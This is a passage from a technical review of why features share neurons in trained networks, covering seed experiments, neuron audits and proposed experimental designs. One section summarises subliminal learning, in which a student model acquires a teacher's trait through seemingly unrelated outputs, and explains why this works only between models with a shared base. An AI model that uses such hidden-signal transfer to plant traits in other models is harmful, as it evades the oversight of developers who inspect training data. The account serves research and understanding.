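Ten seeds are too few to rule out a moderate effect of initialisation on its own. A correlation of −0.12 across ten points is compatible with true values from about −0.7 to 0.55, and each combination had only one training run. The experiment does show that a successful seed's starting weights aren't enough to produce a good model. Starting weights may also not be enough to determine which features share a neuron. If two features share a neuron in one run but not in another with a different seed, the order of the data may be partly responsible.

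### When the order of the data stops mattering

Experiments on image classifiers had already suggested that data order matters most early in training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, copied a partly trained network and finished training the two copies on differently ordered data. They tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two results. If the error stayed low along the whole line, they called the network stable to the noise from data order at the point where it was copied. Standard image classifiers became stable early in training.

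The test measures outputs, but it also gives an indirect hint about neurons. Suppose the first neuron carries "dog" and the second carries "car" in one copy, with incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the two neurons swap roles in the other copy. Halfway between the copies, each neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of 0.5 for both features. A picture of a dog then produces an output of 0.5 for "dog" and 0.5 for "car", so the error is higher there than in either copy.

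Low error along the line therefore suggests that the most important features are on the same neurons in both copies. If so, data order has little influence on where these features go after the point of stability. Rare features could still move, because they contribute little to the average error. The result also isn't direct evidence about networks with different starting weights, since the two copies are identical until their training diverges.

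### Copying a representation from one seed to another

Yang and Park suspected that some of their models generalised better because of how they represented the cities. They tested this by copying the representation of one of the best models into two poor ones. They continued training each poor model on the original kind of data, but added a loss term that penalised the squared distance between its activations after the fifth of six layers and those of the better model. They kept this penalty during fine-tuning.

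The two poor models' scores rose from 0.10 and 0.08 to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to match the better model's predictions instead left both at 0.07, even though their predictions became more like that model's. The lasting effect of the seed was therefore at least partly in the hidden layers.

A similar test worked in Pythia-160M, a public language model with versions trained from ten seeds. Yang and Park taught these models facts about invented people, such as which city someone lived in and which country the city was in. In the test, a model had to name a person's country after learning both facts but never seeing them combined for that person.

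They chose the version that did worst under ordinary fine-tuning and compared several treatments:

| Treatment during fine-tuning | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.222 |
| Penalty for departing from its own earlier layer-10 representation | 0.256 |
| Penalty for departing from a stronger seed's layer-10 representation | 0.403 |

Both treatments restrict how much the representation can change, so the rise from 0.256 to 0.403 is the fairest measure of what the other seed contributed. Copying from layer 2 gave no such advantage. In the larger Pythia-410M, copying from layers 20 and 22 of 24 raised two weak versions from 0.28 and 0.37 to between 0.47 and 0.56.

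Copying a model's representation can help another model even when the source does poorly under ordinary fine-tuning. One of the two Pythia-410M versions used as sources scored only 0.30 under ordinary fine-tuning, less than one of the weak versions it improved. Yang and Park had selected the sources by how well they learned the task while a penalty limited changes to their representations. This kind of score also predicted how much a source would help among the small transformers. The seed seems to affect what a model can learn without reorganising its hidden layers.

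These experiments measure outputs and alter the representation of a whole layer. The penalty matches activations coordinate by coordinate, but these are again the activations passed between layers, not the outputs of hidden neurons. If only the geometry matters, a rotated copy of the activations should work just as well. The experiments don't test this, so they can't show whether the better models divided features among neurons better.

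### Traits that pass only between related models

Yang and Park connect the failure of copied predictions with subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait of a teacher model by training on the teacher's outputs, even when those outputs seem unrelated to the trait. For example, a student can acquire a preference for owls from lists of numbers. According to Yang and Park's summary, this works only if the teacher and the student share a base model.

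A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For an input *x*, its output then differs from the student's by about *J*(*x*)Δ, where *J*(*x*) records how strongly each weight affects each output. If the student takes a small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction

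Σ *J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)Δ,

where the sum runs over the training inputs. The dot product of this direction with Δ is Σ‖*J*(*x*)Δ‖², which can't be negative. Whatever the inputs are about, the step therefore never takes the student directly away from the teacher's change, and it usually takes the student some way along it. If the student has other starting weights, its outputs depend on them in a different way, and the step has no particular reason to follow Δ.

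This is only indirect evidence about initialisation, because models with a shared base usually share their initial training as well as their starting weights. Cloud and colleagues partly separated the two using small handwritten-digit classifiers, where the transfer depended on the teacher and student having the same random starting weights.

Traits fail to pass between networks with different seeds, so the teacher's and student's starting networks must differ in more than the order of their neurons. If order were the only difference, each training step would make the same changes to the corresponding neurons, and the trait would still pass. The networks may distribute features differently among their neurons, but the transfer experiments measure only outputs, so they can't show which features share a neuron.

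## Audits of large models: whether the features on one neuron are unrelated

When a neuron responds to several things, we need chance to explain it only if those things are unrelated. If they share something that the network can detect, training on the data can put them on the same neuron whatever the random seed. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped make the case for polysemantic neurons argued that the field had misinterpreted most of them, and other researchers disputed how much the new evidence shows.

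### The cat and car neuron as a detector of V shapes

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, which described a neuron for cats and cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he interprets the same neuron as a detector of V shapes, which appear both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a pool table's corner and the front end of a bullet train also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

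The pool table and the train are better evidence than the dobermann and the snail, because only the new reading predicts that the neuron will respond to them. The dobermann and the snail are neither cats nor cars, so both readings predict that the neuron will ignore them. A picture of a cat with no V in it, such as one curled up asleep, would provide another test. If the neuron responded to that too, it would be detecting more than a shape.

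There is some reason to think the neuron detects more than a V shape. The pictures that Olah and colleagues generated for it contained eyes, whiskers and shiny car fronts, none of which would be needed to activate a pure V detector. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. This more modest claim is enough to explain the pairing without chance. If the earlier layers represent cats and cars similarly, training would favour putting them on the same neuron.

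Cammarata also found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He suggests trying to describe a neuron without using groups of nouns. This seems useful, since people naturally name the objects in a picture before its shapes. But some combinations are harder to explain this way. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in image models that fire on "poetry" and "dice". Perhaps those neurons detect small dark marks on a pale background, but such descriptions are a little too easy to come up with, and this one would need the same kind of test as the V shape.

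### How a neuron can branch out

Cammarata argues that most of the remaining cases of apparent polysemanticity come from what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first responds to one feature, then also to related features, and then to features related to those. One of his examples is a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

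Each step in this chain makes sense, but the two ends have nothing obvious in common. Feature directions can be related in the same way. Suppose the directions for "iy" and "do it yourself" are at right angles to each other, and the direction for "diy" is at 45 degrees to both. A neuron aligned with "diy" then outputs 1 for "diy" and 0.71 for each of the other two. Anyone who tested the neuron only on "iy" and "do it yourself" would find that it responds equally to both and call it polysemantic.

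Recursive generalization requires intermediate inputs that connect the two ends, unlike a collision, in which two features happen to start on the same neuron and need not be connected.

Chance could still influence which related features share a neuron. The feature for "do it yourself" might have joined a neuron for home repairs or one for independence, depending on small differences in the starting weights. The neuron would combine related features in every run, but not always the same ones.

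### Counting neurons with one main job

Cammarata applied this approach to language models, starting with GPT-2 XL, which he had studied before. In 2023, a project he had launched at OpenAI used GPT-4 to try to explain every neuron in that model, but succeeded for only 1.7% of them. Hindustan Times reports that, with the help of modern AI tools, he now judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons to have just one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so most of the uncertainty comes from the judgements themselves.

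The two audits used different tests on the same model. Suppose a neuron's main feature accounts for 45% of the variation, and a dozen small offshoots account for the rest. A perfect description of the main feature would fall short of the 50% required in 2023, although the neuron could still count as having one main meaning.

The figures are higher for Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron "poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. *I Can See Everything*, thezvi's commentary on the essay, warns against treating the move from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. The two figures come from different models and different tests. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and promises details in a companion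 paper.

A pole is one side of a neuron's output, either positive or negative. The distinction matters in Qwen3-32B because a hidden neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, and only one of them first passes through a function that blocks most negative values. GPT-2's activation function never outputs less than about −0.17, so its neurons effectively have one pole.

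Counting poles is reasonable for interpreting a network, but it can hide the kind of sharing that Lecomte's theory predicts. When "dog" and "aeroplane" share a neuron with opposite signs, each pole represents exactly one feature, so an audit of poles would flag none of the polysemantic neurons in his autoencoder.

If every neuron in Qwen3-32B has two poles and 90% of all poles have one main job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole. The most important number for the question of chance is how many of those neurons have unrelated jobs at their two poles, which this range doesn't measure.

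### How the judgements were made

An auditor looks at the inputs that activate a neuron and tries to find one description that covers them. For the cat and car neuron, Cammarata went back to a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and asked what single thing they might show. Other cases took more work, such as a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses containing Base64, a code that represents data as ordinary letters and digits. Decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali revealed more "pr" words.

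The Base64 case is easy to reproduce by hand. Base64 turns every three letters into four characters; for example, "pro" becomes "cHJv". Replacing the "o" with another lower-case letter changes only the last character, so "cHJ" is a fairly reliable sign of "pr" when the word begins at the start of a three-letter group. A network trained on enough encoded text can learn this connection, even though the characters look meaningless to a person.

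This is good evidence that auditors can mistake a single feature for several. The same persistence could also cause the opposite mistake, because someone who keeps looking for a common theme will sometimes find one by accident. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has raised a similar objection. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he finds the work interesting but thinks its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

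In the essay, Cammarata suggests treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, arguing that they share a neuron because they are similar in how the network processes them. He also argues that calling a neuron polysemantic often reflects the observer more than the neuron. His argument answers Nanda where there is independent evidence that the features are similar, as with the decoded "pr" words, but it is circular where the only evidence is that they share a neuron.

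How much a loose definition matters depends on how often an auditor would find a link between features that have none. In the Qwen3-32B audit, about 97% of poles had either one main job or two related ones. Suppose that the auditor always recognises real links, and that the remaining 3% are all unrelated mixtures. The true share of poles with unrelated features would then be:

| How often the auditor finds a link between unrelated features | Poles that mix unrelated features |
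| --- | --- |
| Never | 3% |
| 50% of the time | 6% |
| 80% of the time | 15% |
| 90% of the time | 30% |

A simple control could measure this error rate by mixing the strongest examples from two randomly chosen neurons and giving them to the same auditor as if they came from one neuron. A low rate of false links would make the 90% estimate much more convincing.

According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also thinks it will be hard to guarantee a full picture of what a neuron does, even if part of its job is clear. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. It also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work inside. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's, because researchers could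 know the main job of most neurons without knowing how they work together. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary.

### One word with two meanings

Words with several meanings are another source of false positives in language models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* pointed out in April 2026 that a neuron that merely tracks the word "bank", whether it refers to rivers or savings, can look polysemantic to anyone who classifies its inputs by meaning.

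The way language models read text makes this almost unavoidable in the early layers. A model starts with the same embedding for "bank" in both senses, and only the surrounding words can separate them. Write the two inputs to a neuron as **s** + **d**₁ and **s** + **d**₂, where **s** comes from the word itself and the other parts come from its context. If these parts are all at right angles and the context parts have equal length, the cosine of the angle between the inputs is

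‖**s**‖² / (‖**s**‖² + ‖**d**‖²).

When the word contributes 80% of the squared length, the cosine between the inputs for its two senses is 0.8. Even a neuron with random incoming weights will then usually respond similarly to both senses. A new seed changes the neuron's weights but mostly preserves the overlap between the inputs, so this kind of sharing should recur.

One could test whether the neuron tracks the word "bank" or its financial meaning by comparing its response to "bank" in a non-financial sense with its response to "lender". The first response should be stronger if the neuron tracks the word form, and the second if it tracks the financial meaning.

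Automatic scores don't avoid the problem. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) score how clearly a neuron's activations separate one concept from another, in order to compare language models with sparse autoencoders. Their score uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and, on the usual scale, 1 when they don't overlap. If a neuron is simply on or off, the distance works out as follows:

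| Active on inputs with the first concept | Active on inputs with the second concept | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 0.73 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.12 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 |

The last row could easily come from the two senses of "bank" or from two unrelated features that collided by chance. A high score can also mislead. If a neuron always outputs 1 for dogs and 3 for violins, the distance is 1, even though the neuron responds to both. The score measures whether two concepts can be told apart from the neuron's output, not whether they are related.

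### Small circuits made of neurons

Another way to audit neurons is to count how many a model needs for a particular task. The part of a network that carries out a task is called a circuit. Researchers often trace circuits through the entries of a sparse autoencoder because they assume neurons are too mixed to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that circuits traced through hidden neurons were as sparse as those traced through autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

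This would be unlikely if the layer's axes were arbitrary, because a random rotation would make a task that had depended on 100 neurons depend a little on nearly all of them. Training must therefore have aligned much of the computation with individual neurons.

A neuron can serve several unrelated tasks even if two circuits traced in the same model share no neurons. In a model with 500,000 neurons and 10,000 tasks, each using 100 neurons chosen at random, the average neuron would take part in two unrelated tasks. But any two tasks would share only 0.02 neurons on average, so comparing one pair of circuits would have about a 2% chance of revealing any overlap. To detect unrelated sharing, researchers would have to trace many circuits in the same model and count how often each neuron appears.

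### The sharing that remains

The strongest evidence against widespread chance collisions comes from a change to InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of them are with ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same model size and training data. In a layer of 1,024 neurons, about ten at most would still be hard to interpret. If random starting weights often put unrelated features on the same neuron at that width, more such neurons should have remained, unless the new architecture also helped training to separate the features.

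The result is also evidence against a simple shortage of neurons, since the improved model is no larger. Cammarata blames weak interpretability tools and architectural problems that made the later layers "overflow". The architectural problems could still involve a shortage of neurons in particular layers, because changing the architecture can change how many features a layer has to represent.

Audits of a neuron's main features can also miss its weak responses. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 for its main feature and 0.05 for each of 100 unrelated features, all equally common and independent. The main feature accounts for 80% of the variation in the neuron's output, and nearly all the examples that activate the neuron most strongly will contain it. The other 100 features would barely show in an audit, though together they account for the remaining 20%. These small weights could be left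 over from the random initialisation, or the network could be using them because it has more features than neurons.

A neuron with one main meaning need not have that meaning in every training run. Gurnee and colleagues found close counterparts across seeds for only about 1% of neurons in GPT2-medium and 4% in GPT2-small, far below the 70% of neurons with one main meaning in GPT-2 XL. The models differ in size and the thresholds are not comparable, but the gap is large. The seed may often determine which coherent set of features a neuron represents. Alternatively, neurons in different runs may share a main meaning but have different secondary meanings, which would lower their correlation.

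Some of the poles that nobody yet understands may respond to a single feature that is hard to recognise, as the "pr" neuron did before Cammarata decoded its inputs. Others may mix features because of an early collision, or because the layer is too crowded. Qwen3-32B has a higher share of readable units than GPT-2 XL, but this doesn't help distinguish collisions from crowding. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million hidden neurons, more than five times as many as GPT-2 XL, and both problems should become less common when there are more neurons for each feature.

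## Experimental designs that separate chance from structure in the data

Two features may share a neuron because of a collision, crowding or a relation in the data. To find out which, researchers have to change one possible cause, hold the others fixed and check whether the same features still share a neuron. Several suitable designs exist, but researchers have mostly used them to study other outcomes, such as a model's loss.

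### Untrained networks as a baseline

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a measurement gives the same result on trained and untrained networks, that result can't be evidence of what training did.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and copies of them with random weights. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 dictionary entries and had another language model describe what activated each one. They then tested how well that model could use the description to recognise the tokens that activated the entry.

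In many settings, the description scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. A control that gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared scored near chance. The other random networks kept each token's embedding fixed, so their inputs still contained a pattern to find. Most entries in these networks responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer, while entries in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, a difference that the description scores did not reflect.

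Audits of neurons also need to be tested on neurons with random weights. If a neuron has random weights for 256 independent, equally common features, the strongest feature accounts on average for less than 4% of the variation in its output. An auditor who still finds one main function for most such neurons is either detecting relations between the inputs or imagining a common theme.

Untrained networks can also resemble one another. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, recorded how similarly each of 162 trained models represented pairs of photographs, using 22,248 photographs in all. They broke each model's similarities down into 50 dimensions and scored how well each dimension recurred in other models, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match. They also scored Gaussian noise, raw pixels and untrained versions of 79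 architectures:

| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Raw pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Trained models | Other trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Other untrained networks | 0.223 |

Noise scores slightly above zero because the method sets low scores to zero but keeps the roughly 5% of chance matches that exceed its threshold. More surprisingly, the untrained networks in the last row agreed with each other about as well as trained networks did, presumably because they all processed the same photographs in similar ways. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence of learning unless untrained networks agree less or, as here, agree on different things. Like CKA, the scores can't show which features share a neuron.

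A baseline can also mislead when it differs from the trained network in more than training. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) compared small image networks with recordings of human brain activity. For the first visual area of the brain, the untrained network had a correlation of 0.053 and the network trained with backpropagation had 0.022. But the networks were trained on images 32 pixels wide and tested on images 224 pixels wide. The difference disappeared when the test images were also 32 pixels wide, and a later analysis that put all units on the same scale reversed the difference. The networks trained with two of the other learning rules also started with weights about 2.4 times as large as the untrained network's, so it wasn't a matched control for them.

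Heap and colleagues had a similar problem with scale. Random weights drawn to match the size of the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than the actual starting weights did. A good baseline for studying neurons would include both kinds of random network. But it wouldn't show whether the starting weights determined which features share a neuron, because testing that requires varying the starting weights while keeping everything else fixed.

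### Crossing the sources of randomness

Researchers can easily vary fewer sources of randomness than they intend. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed controlled the starting weights and dropout but not the data order, so all three runs in each group used the same batches in the same order. If two features had shared a neuron in all three runs, the data order could have been the reason.

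A common approach is to vary one source of randomness at a time. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) did this with 300-million-parameter language models, training five for each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both starting weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Each source alone seems to produce nearly all the variation, which would require the two to interact.

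Suppose the loss of a run is

*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *c*ᵢⱼ,

where μ is the overall average, *a*ᵢ is the effect of initialisation *i*, *b*ⱼ is the effect of data order *j* and *c*ᵢⱼ is an effect of that particular combination. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be the variances of these three effects. Runs that differ only in their starting weights have a variance of *A* + *C*, and runs that differ only in data order have *B* + *C*. When both differ, the variance is *A* + *B* + *C*. Adding the first two and subtracting the third therefore gives *C*.

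With the figures above, the starting weights alone account for about 23% of the variance, data order alone for about 14%, and their interaction for about 63%. These percentages are very uncertain, because a standard deviation estimated from five runs is typically off by about a third.

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained image generators, using about 25 runs per condition, and scored them by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. The randomness in this training comes from the starting weights, the data order and the noise that the loss adds at every step.

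| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of the score |
| --- | --- |
| All three sources | 0.438 |
| Training noise | 0.336 |
| Starting weights | 0.294 |
| Data order | 0.221 |
| None of them | 0.047 |

The three single-source variances add up to 29% more than the variance with everything free. This again suggests interaction, but an excess of that size could be sampling error even with 25 runs. In the last row, which serves as a control, rounding differences between processors moved the final weights apart by about 5% to 6% of their length but hardly affected the score.

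Dufour and colleagues then trained ten initialisations with each of 15 combinations of data order and noise. The rankings of the initialisations under two different combinations had an average correlation of 0.36, so only about a third of the variation between initialisations under one combination carried over to another. The best initialisation overall came first under five of the 15 combinations. This is much better evidence of interaction, and it agrees with Yang and Park's smaller crossed experiment, in which a good initialisation generally didn't stay good with other data orders.

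A grid with one measurement per cell can't separate interaction from measurement error. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which trained agents to act in simulated mazes, solves this by evaluating the same weights several times on each map. Its model has separate variances for the seed, the map, the combination of the two and the evaluation noise. For *n*ₛ seeds, *n*ₘ maps and *n*ᵣ evaluations of each combination, the average score has a variance of

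σ²(seed)/*n*ₛ + σ²(map)/*n*ₘ + σ²(seed × map)/(*n*ₛ*n*ₘ) + σ²(noise)/(*n*ₛ*n*ₘ*n*ᵣ).

More evaluations shrink only the last term. The equivalent in a study of neurons would be testing the same networks on more text, which makes each measurement more precise but can't replace additional training runs.

The choice of training examples is another source of chance. If dogs and aeroplanes happen to appear together unusually often in one collection of photographs, every network trained on it may represent them as related. Training on a second sample from the same source would reveal the accident, while reshuffling the first would not. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) separated the effects of batch order and training data by giving every network identical starting weights. Batch order produced a standard deviation of 0.005, and the choice of training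 data produced 0.012. The figure for training data rose to 0.031 with a different method of ordering the batches, which the paper treats as interaction. But both training-data figures appear to come from only three data splits, and two such estimates would differ by this much about a quarter of the time by chance.

The effect of each source of randomness also depends on what is measured. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), starting weights and data order didn't affect accuracy on familiar kinds of input, but either could change accuracy on unfamiliar kinds by more than 90 percentage points in extreme cases. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models that differed only in their starting weights scored very differently on some benchmarks, but their scores on one benchmark and their overall prediction quality stayed fairly stable. A single failed run can also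 distort the comparison, and *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports one such run among its three larger models.

A crossed experiment on neurons has to record which pairs of features share a neuron, because in Lecomte's autoencoder a new seed changes which features are paired far more than it changes the number of pairs.

### Widening the layer

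Adding neurons affects capacity-driven sharing and collisions differently. In the simplest version of Scherlis and colleagues' capacity account, sharing stops once there are as many neurons as features. The collision formula, *n*²/(4*m*) for *n* features and *m* neurons, predicts that sharing continues beyond that point.

The table below gives the numbers for 256 features under each of the two accounts. The capacity column assumes that the network stores every feature, with at most two per neuron, and that features share neurons only when there are fewer neurons than features.

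| Neurons | Shared neurons expected from collisions | Shared neurons required by lack of capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 192 | 85 | 64 |
| 256 | 64 | 0 |
| 512 | 32 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 0 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 0 |

Experiments with 128 neurons can't distinguish the two accounts, because every neuron has to carry two features. The accounts differ most clearly at widths well above 256. If collisions leave about eight shared neurons on average at a width of 2,048, only about one run in 3,000 would have none. A single run can therefore be strong evidence against one account or the other, but checking that the number of shared neurons halves with each doubling of width takes several seeds.

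Among the four widths with enough neurons for every feature, the formula is least accurate at 256, where about 21 neurons would start as the favourite of three or more features, compared with about two at 1,024. A small departure from the prediction at 256 neurons would therefore be weak evidence against the theory.

Some sharing doesn't depend on width. If relations in the data always join the same 20 pairs of features, the number of pairs that share a neuron levels off at about 20 as the layer gets wider. If chance also joins some pairs, the number would fall and then flatten out, and the level where it flattens would estimate how many pairs the data join.

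The sweep is harder to interpret when nobody knows the number of features, because a wider network may learn more of them. If the number of features always equals the number of neurons, collisions affect a quarter of the neurons at every width, so a constant proportion of mixed neurons doesn't rule out chance.

Width can also change how a network trains. If every layer starts with weights of about 0.03, the rough calculation for two-layer networks implies that the weights have to change by about four times their starting size with 256 neurons, but by only half of it with 2,048. The widest network is closer to lazy training, which preserves random mixtures of features, so it could have more polysemantic neurons than the narrow one. To avoid this, the starting weights should shrink in proportion to 1/√*m*, as they do in Lecomte's model. An L1 penalty that is harmless at 256 neurons could also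 drive all the weights to zero at 2,048, so it needs checking too.

Even when a network has spare width, features may share a neuron for reasons other than chance. Shi and colleagues point out that spare width alone doesn't determine how much a network gains from overlapping features. Dropout, for example, can make mixed neurons useful even when there are four neurons for every feature. A width sweep can rule out a shortage of neurons as the cause, but testing whether features are grouped at random requires comparing networks trained from different seeds.

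### Looking for pairs that recur

Researchers can also list the pairs of features that share a neuron in each run and compare the lists, without matching neurons across networks.

Lecomte's model gives a chance level for this comparison. With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, each of the 32,640 possible pairs has a chance of about 1/2,048 of sharing a neuron, which gives about 16 shared pairs per run. The expected number that two runs have in common is

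32,640 × (1/2,048)² ≈ 0.008.

With more runs, some coincidences become likely, but a pair that appears three times remains very unlikely:

| Runs | Expected pairs found in at least two runs | Expected pairs found in at least three runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.008 | – |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.00004 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.004 |

If "dog" and "aeroplane" share a neuron in three of ten runs, something common to those runs almost certainly favours the pairing. The test is less sensitive to weak preferences. If the data give two features a 50% chance of sharing a neuron in each run, the pair has a 95% chance of sharing one in at least three of ten runs. If the chance per run is 10%, that figure falls to 7%.

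These figures assume that all features are equally likely to share a neuron. In real data, rare features may be more likely to share than common ones. Suppose all 16 pairs in every run come from the same 32 rare features, paired at random. Two runs would then have about 0.5 pairs in common, more than 60 times the number calculated above, even though no two features are specifically related. Shuffling the feature names within each run, but only among features that are about equally common and important, gives a fairer chance level. This keeps the number of shared neurons but breaks any link between particular features.

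The results also depend on how sharing is defined. It is fairly clear which neuron carries a feature in Lecomte's experiments, but a neuron in a language model may respond strongly to one feature and weakly to hundreds. A low threshold would count so many pairs of features as sharing a neuron that the same pairs would routinely recur across runs. Researchers would have to choose the features and the threshold before looking at the results, and test every run on the same inputs.

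The comparison becomes more informative when the runs are crossed. If each run has 16 shared pairs and a single source decides all of them, two runs should have approximately these numbers in common:

| Difference between the two runs | Starting weights decide | Data order decides | Their combination decides | Relations in the data decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data order | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
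| Starting weights | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

Pairs of features can recur across runs because the runs share something arbitrary. For instance, the medical networks with identical starting weights would repeat the same collisions every time. Recurrence also doesn't show that two features are related in meaning, since the two senses of "bank" should recur together as well. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* notes that earlier work on polysemanticity, including Lecomte's, didn't check for shared words. Comparing inputs that share a word, a meaning, both or neither would separate the effect of shared words from that of shared meaning.

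### Splitting a shared neuron

A more direct test is to separate two features that share a neuron and see whether further training recombines them. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests a way to separate them. The experimenter duplicates the neuron, halves the outgoing weights of both copies so that the next layer receives the same total, adds a little noise to the incoming weights and continues training, in the hope that each copy will take over one feature. The paper proposes this as a remedy and gives no results for it.

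The equations of Lecomte's autoencoder suggest that duplicating a neuron shared by two features, with a little noise, would separate them about half the time. Incoming and outgoing weights are the same in that model, so both are divided by √2, which gives "dog" a weight of 0.71 on each copy and "aeroplane" −0.71. Suppose the noise changes the dog weights to 0.72 and 0.70. The winner-take-all dynamic eventually removes the smaller one, leaving "dog" on the first copy. "Aeroplane" goes through the same process separately, because its weights have the opposite sign and the two features don't interfere. If its noise is independent, it is equally likely to settle on either copy.

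Duplicating all 16 shared neurons would therefore leave about eight still shared, and a second round would leave about four. The process would also take more than a few training steps, because with a penalty of λ = 0.01, a difference of 0.02 between two weights takes roughly 300 units of training time to become decisive.

One failed attempt to separate two features is very weak evidence of why they share a neuron, but the experimenter can return to the same network and try again with different noise. Two features that share a neuron by chance would stay together five times in a row only about 3% of the time. Features that always occur together in the data should stay together much more often, because training pushes their weights in the same direction.

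Duplication also adds a neuron, so it could separate features that shared one only because there were too few neurons. The copy should therefore replace a neuron that represents no feature. Lecomte's network with 1,024 neurons would have nearly 800 of these. A crowded network may have none, and the test then can't distinguish sharing caused by a shortage of neurons from sharing caused by a chance collision.

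In another version, the experimenter separates the features by hand instead of using noise, putting "dog" on one copy and "aeroplane" on the other. The experimenter then trains the shared and separated networks for equally long and compares their losses. If the losses are the same, nothing in the data favours sharing. The comparison would also provide some of the evidence that *What Causes Polysemanticity?* calls for on how much performance depends on polysemanticity.

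A useful check is whether the separated features move back together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* shows a small sparse autoencoder whose entries begin nearly monosemantic and become mixed during training because mixing lowers the error. That autoencoder had three entries for four features, so the example illustrates crowding as much as relations in the data. Features staying apart is weaker evidence, because an L1 penalty can hold either layout in place even when the other has a slightly lower loss.

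### Changing how often features occur together

The remaining intervention changes the data instead of the network. The experimenter trains again from the same starting weights but varies how often two features appear in the same input. Each feature's overall frequency has to stay the same, because changing it would also change how important it is to represent that feature.

Suppose "dog" and "aeroplane" each appear in 1% of inputs and share a neuron with opposite signs. Every input that contains both produces a squared error of 2. If the features are independent, these inputs add only 0.0002 to the average error over all inputs. If half of the dog inputs also contain an aeroplane, they add 0.01, which creates much stronger training pressure to represent the two features in separate neurons.

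Beyond some point, more co-occurrence could increase sharing instead of reducing it. If the features always appear together, one neuron with a weight of 0.71 for each can reconstruct both perfectly. Its output is 1.41, compared with a total of 2 for two separate neurons, so the L1 penalty favours the shared neuron. Sharing could therefore fall and then rise as co-occurrence increases, and an experiment with only two levels of co-occurrence might find no difference between them.

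The merged dictionary entries in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* are related evidence, but that result is about the optimal solution, whereas whether two features collide in one neuron depends on the initialisation.

Changing how often two features appear together is hard to do cleanly in real photographs. Adding aeroplanes to pictures of dogs also changes the backgrounds, and pasted objects can leave edges that a network may learn to detect. Making the same change to pairs of features that don't share a neuron would show how much of the effect comes from the editing. A positive result shows that co-occurrence can affect whether two features share a neuron, but doesn't prove that it did so in the original network.

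No single design covers all the causes:

| Design | Explanation it can rule out | Result needed | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
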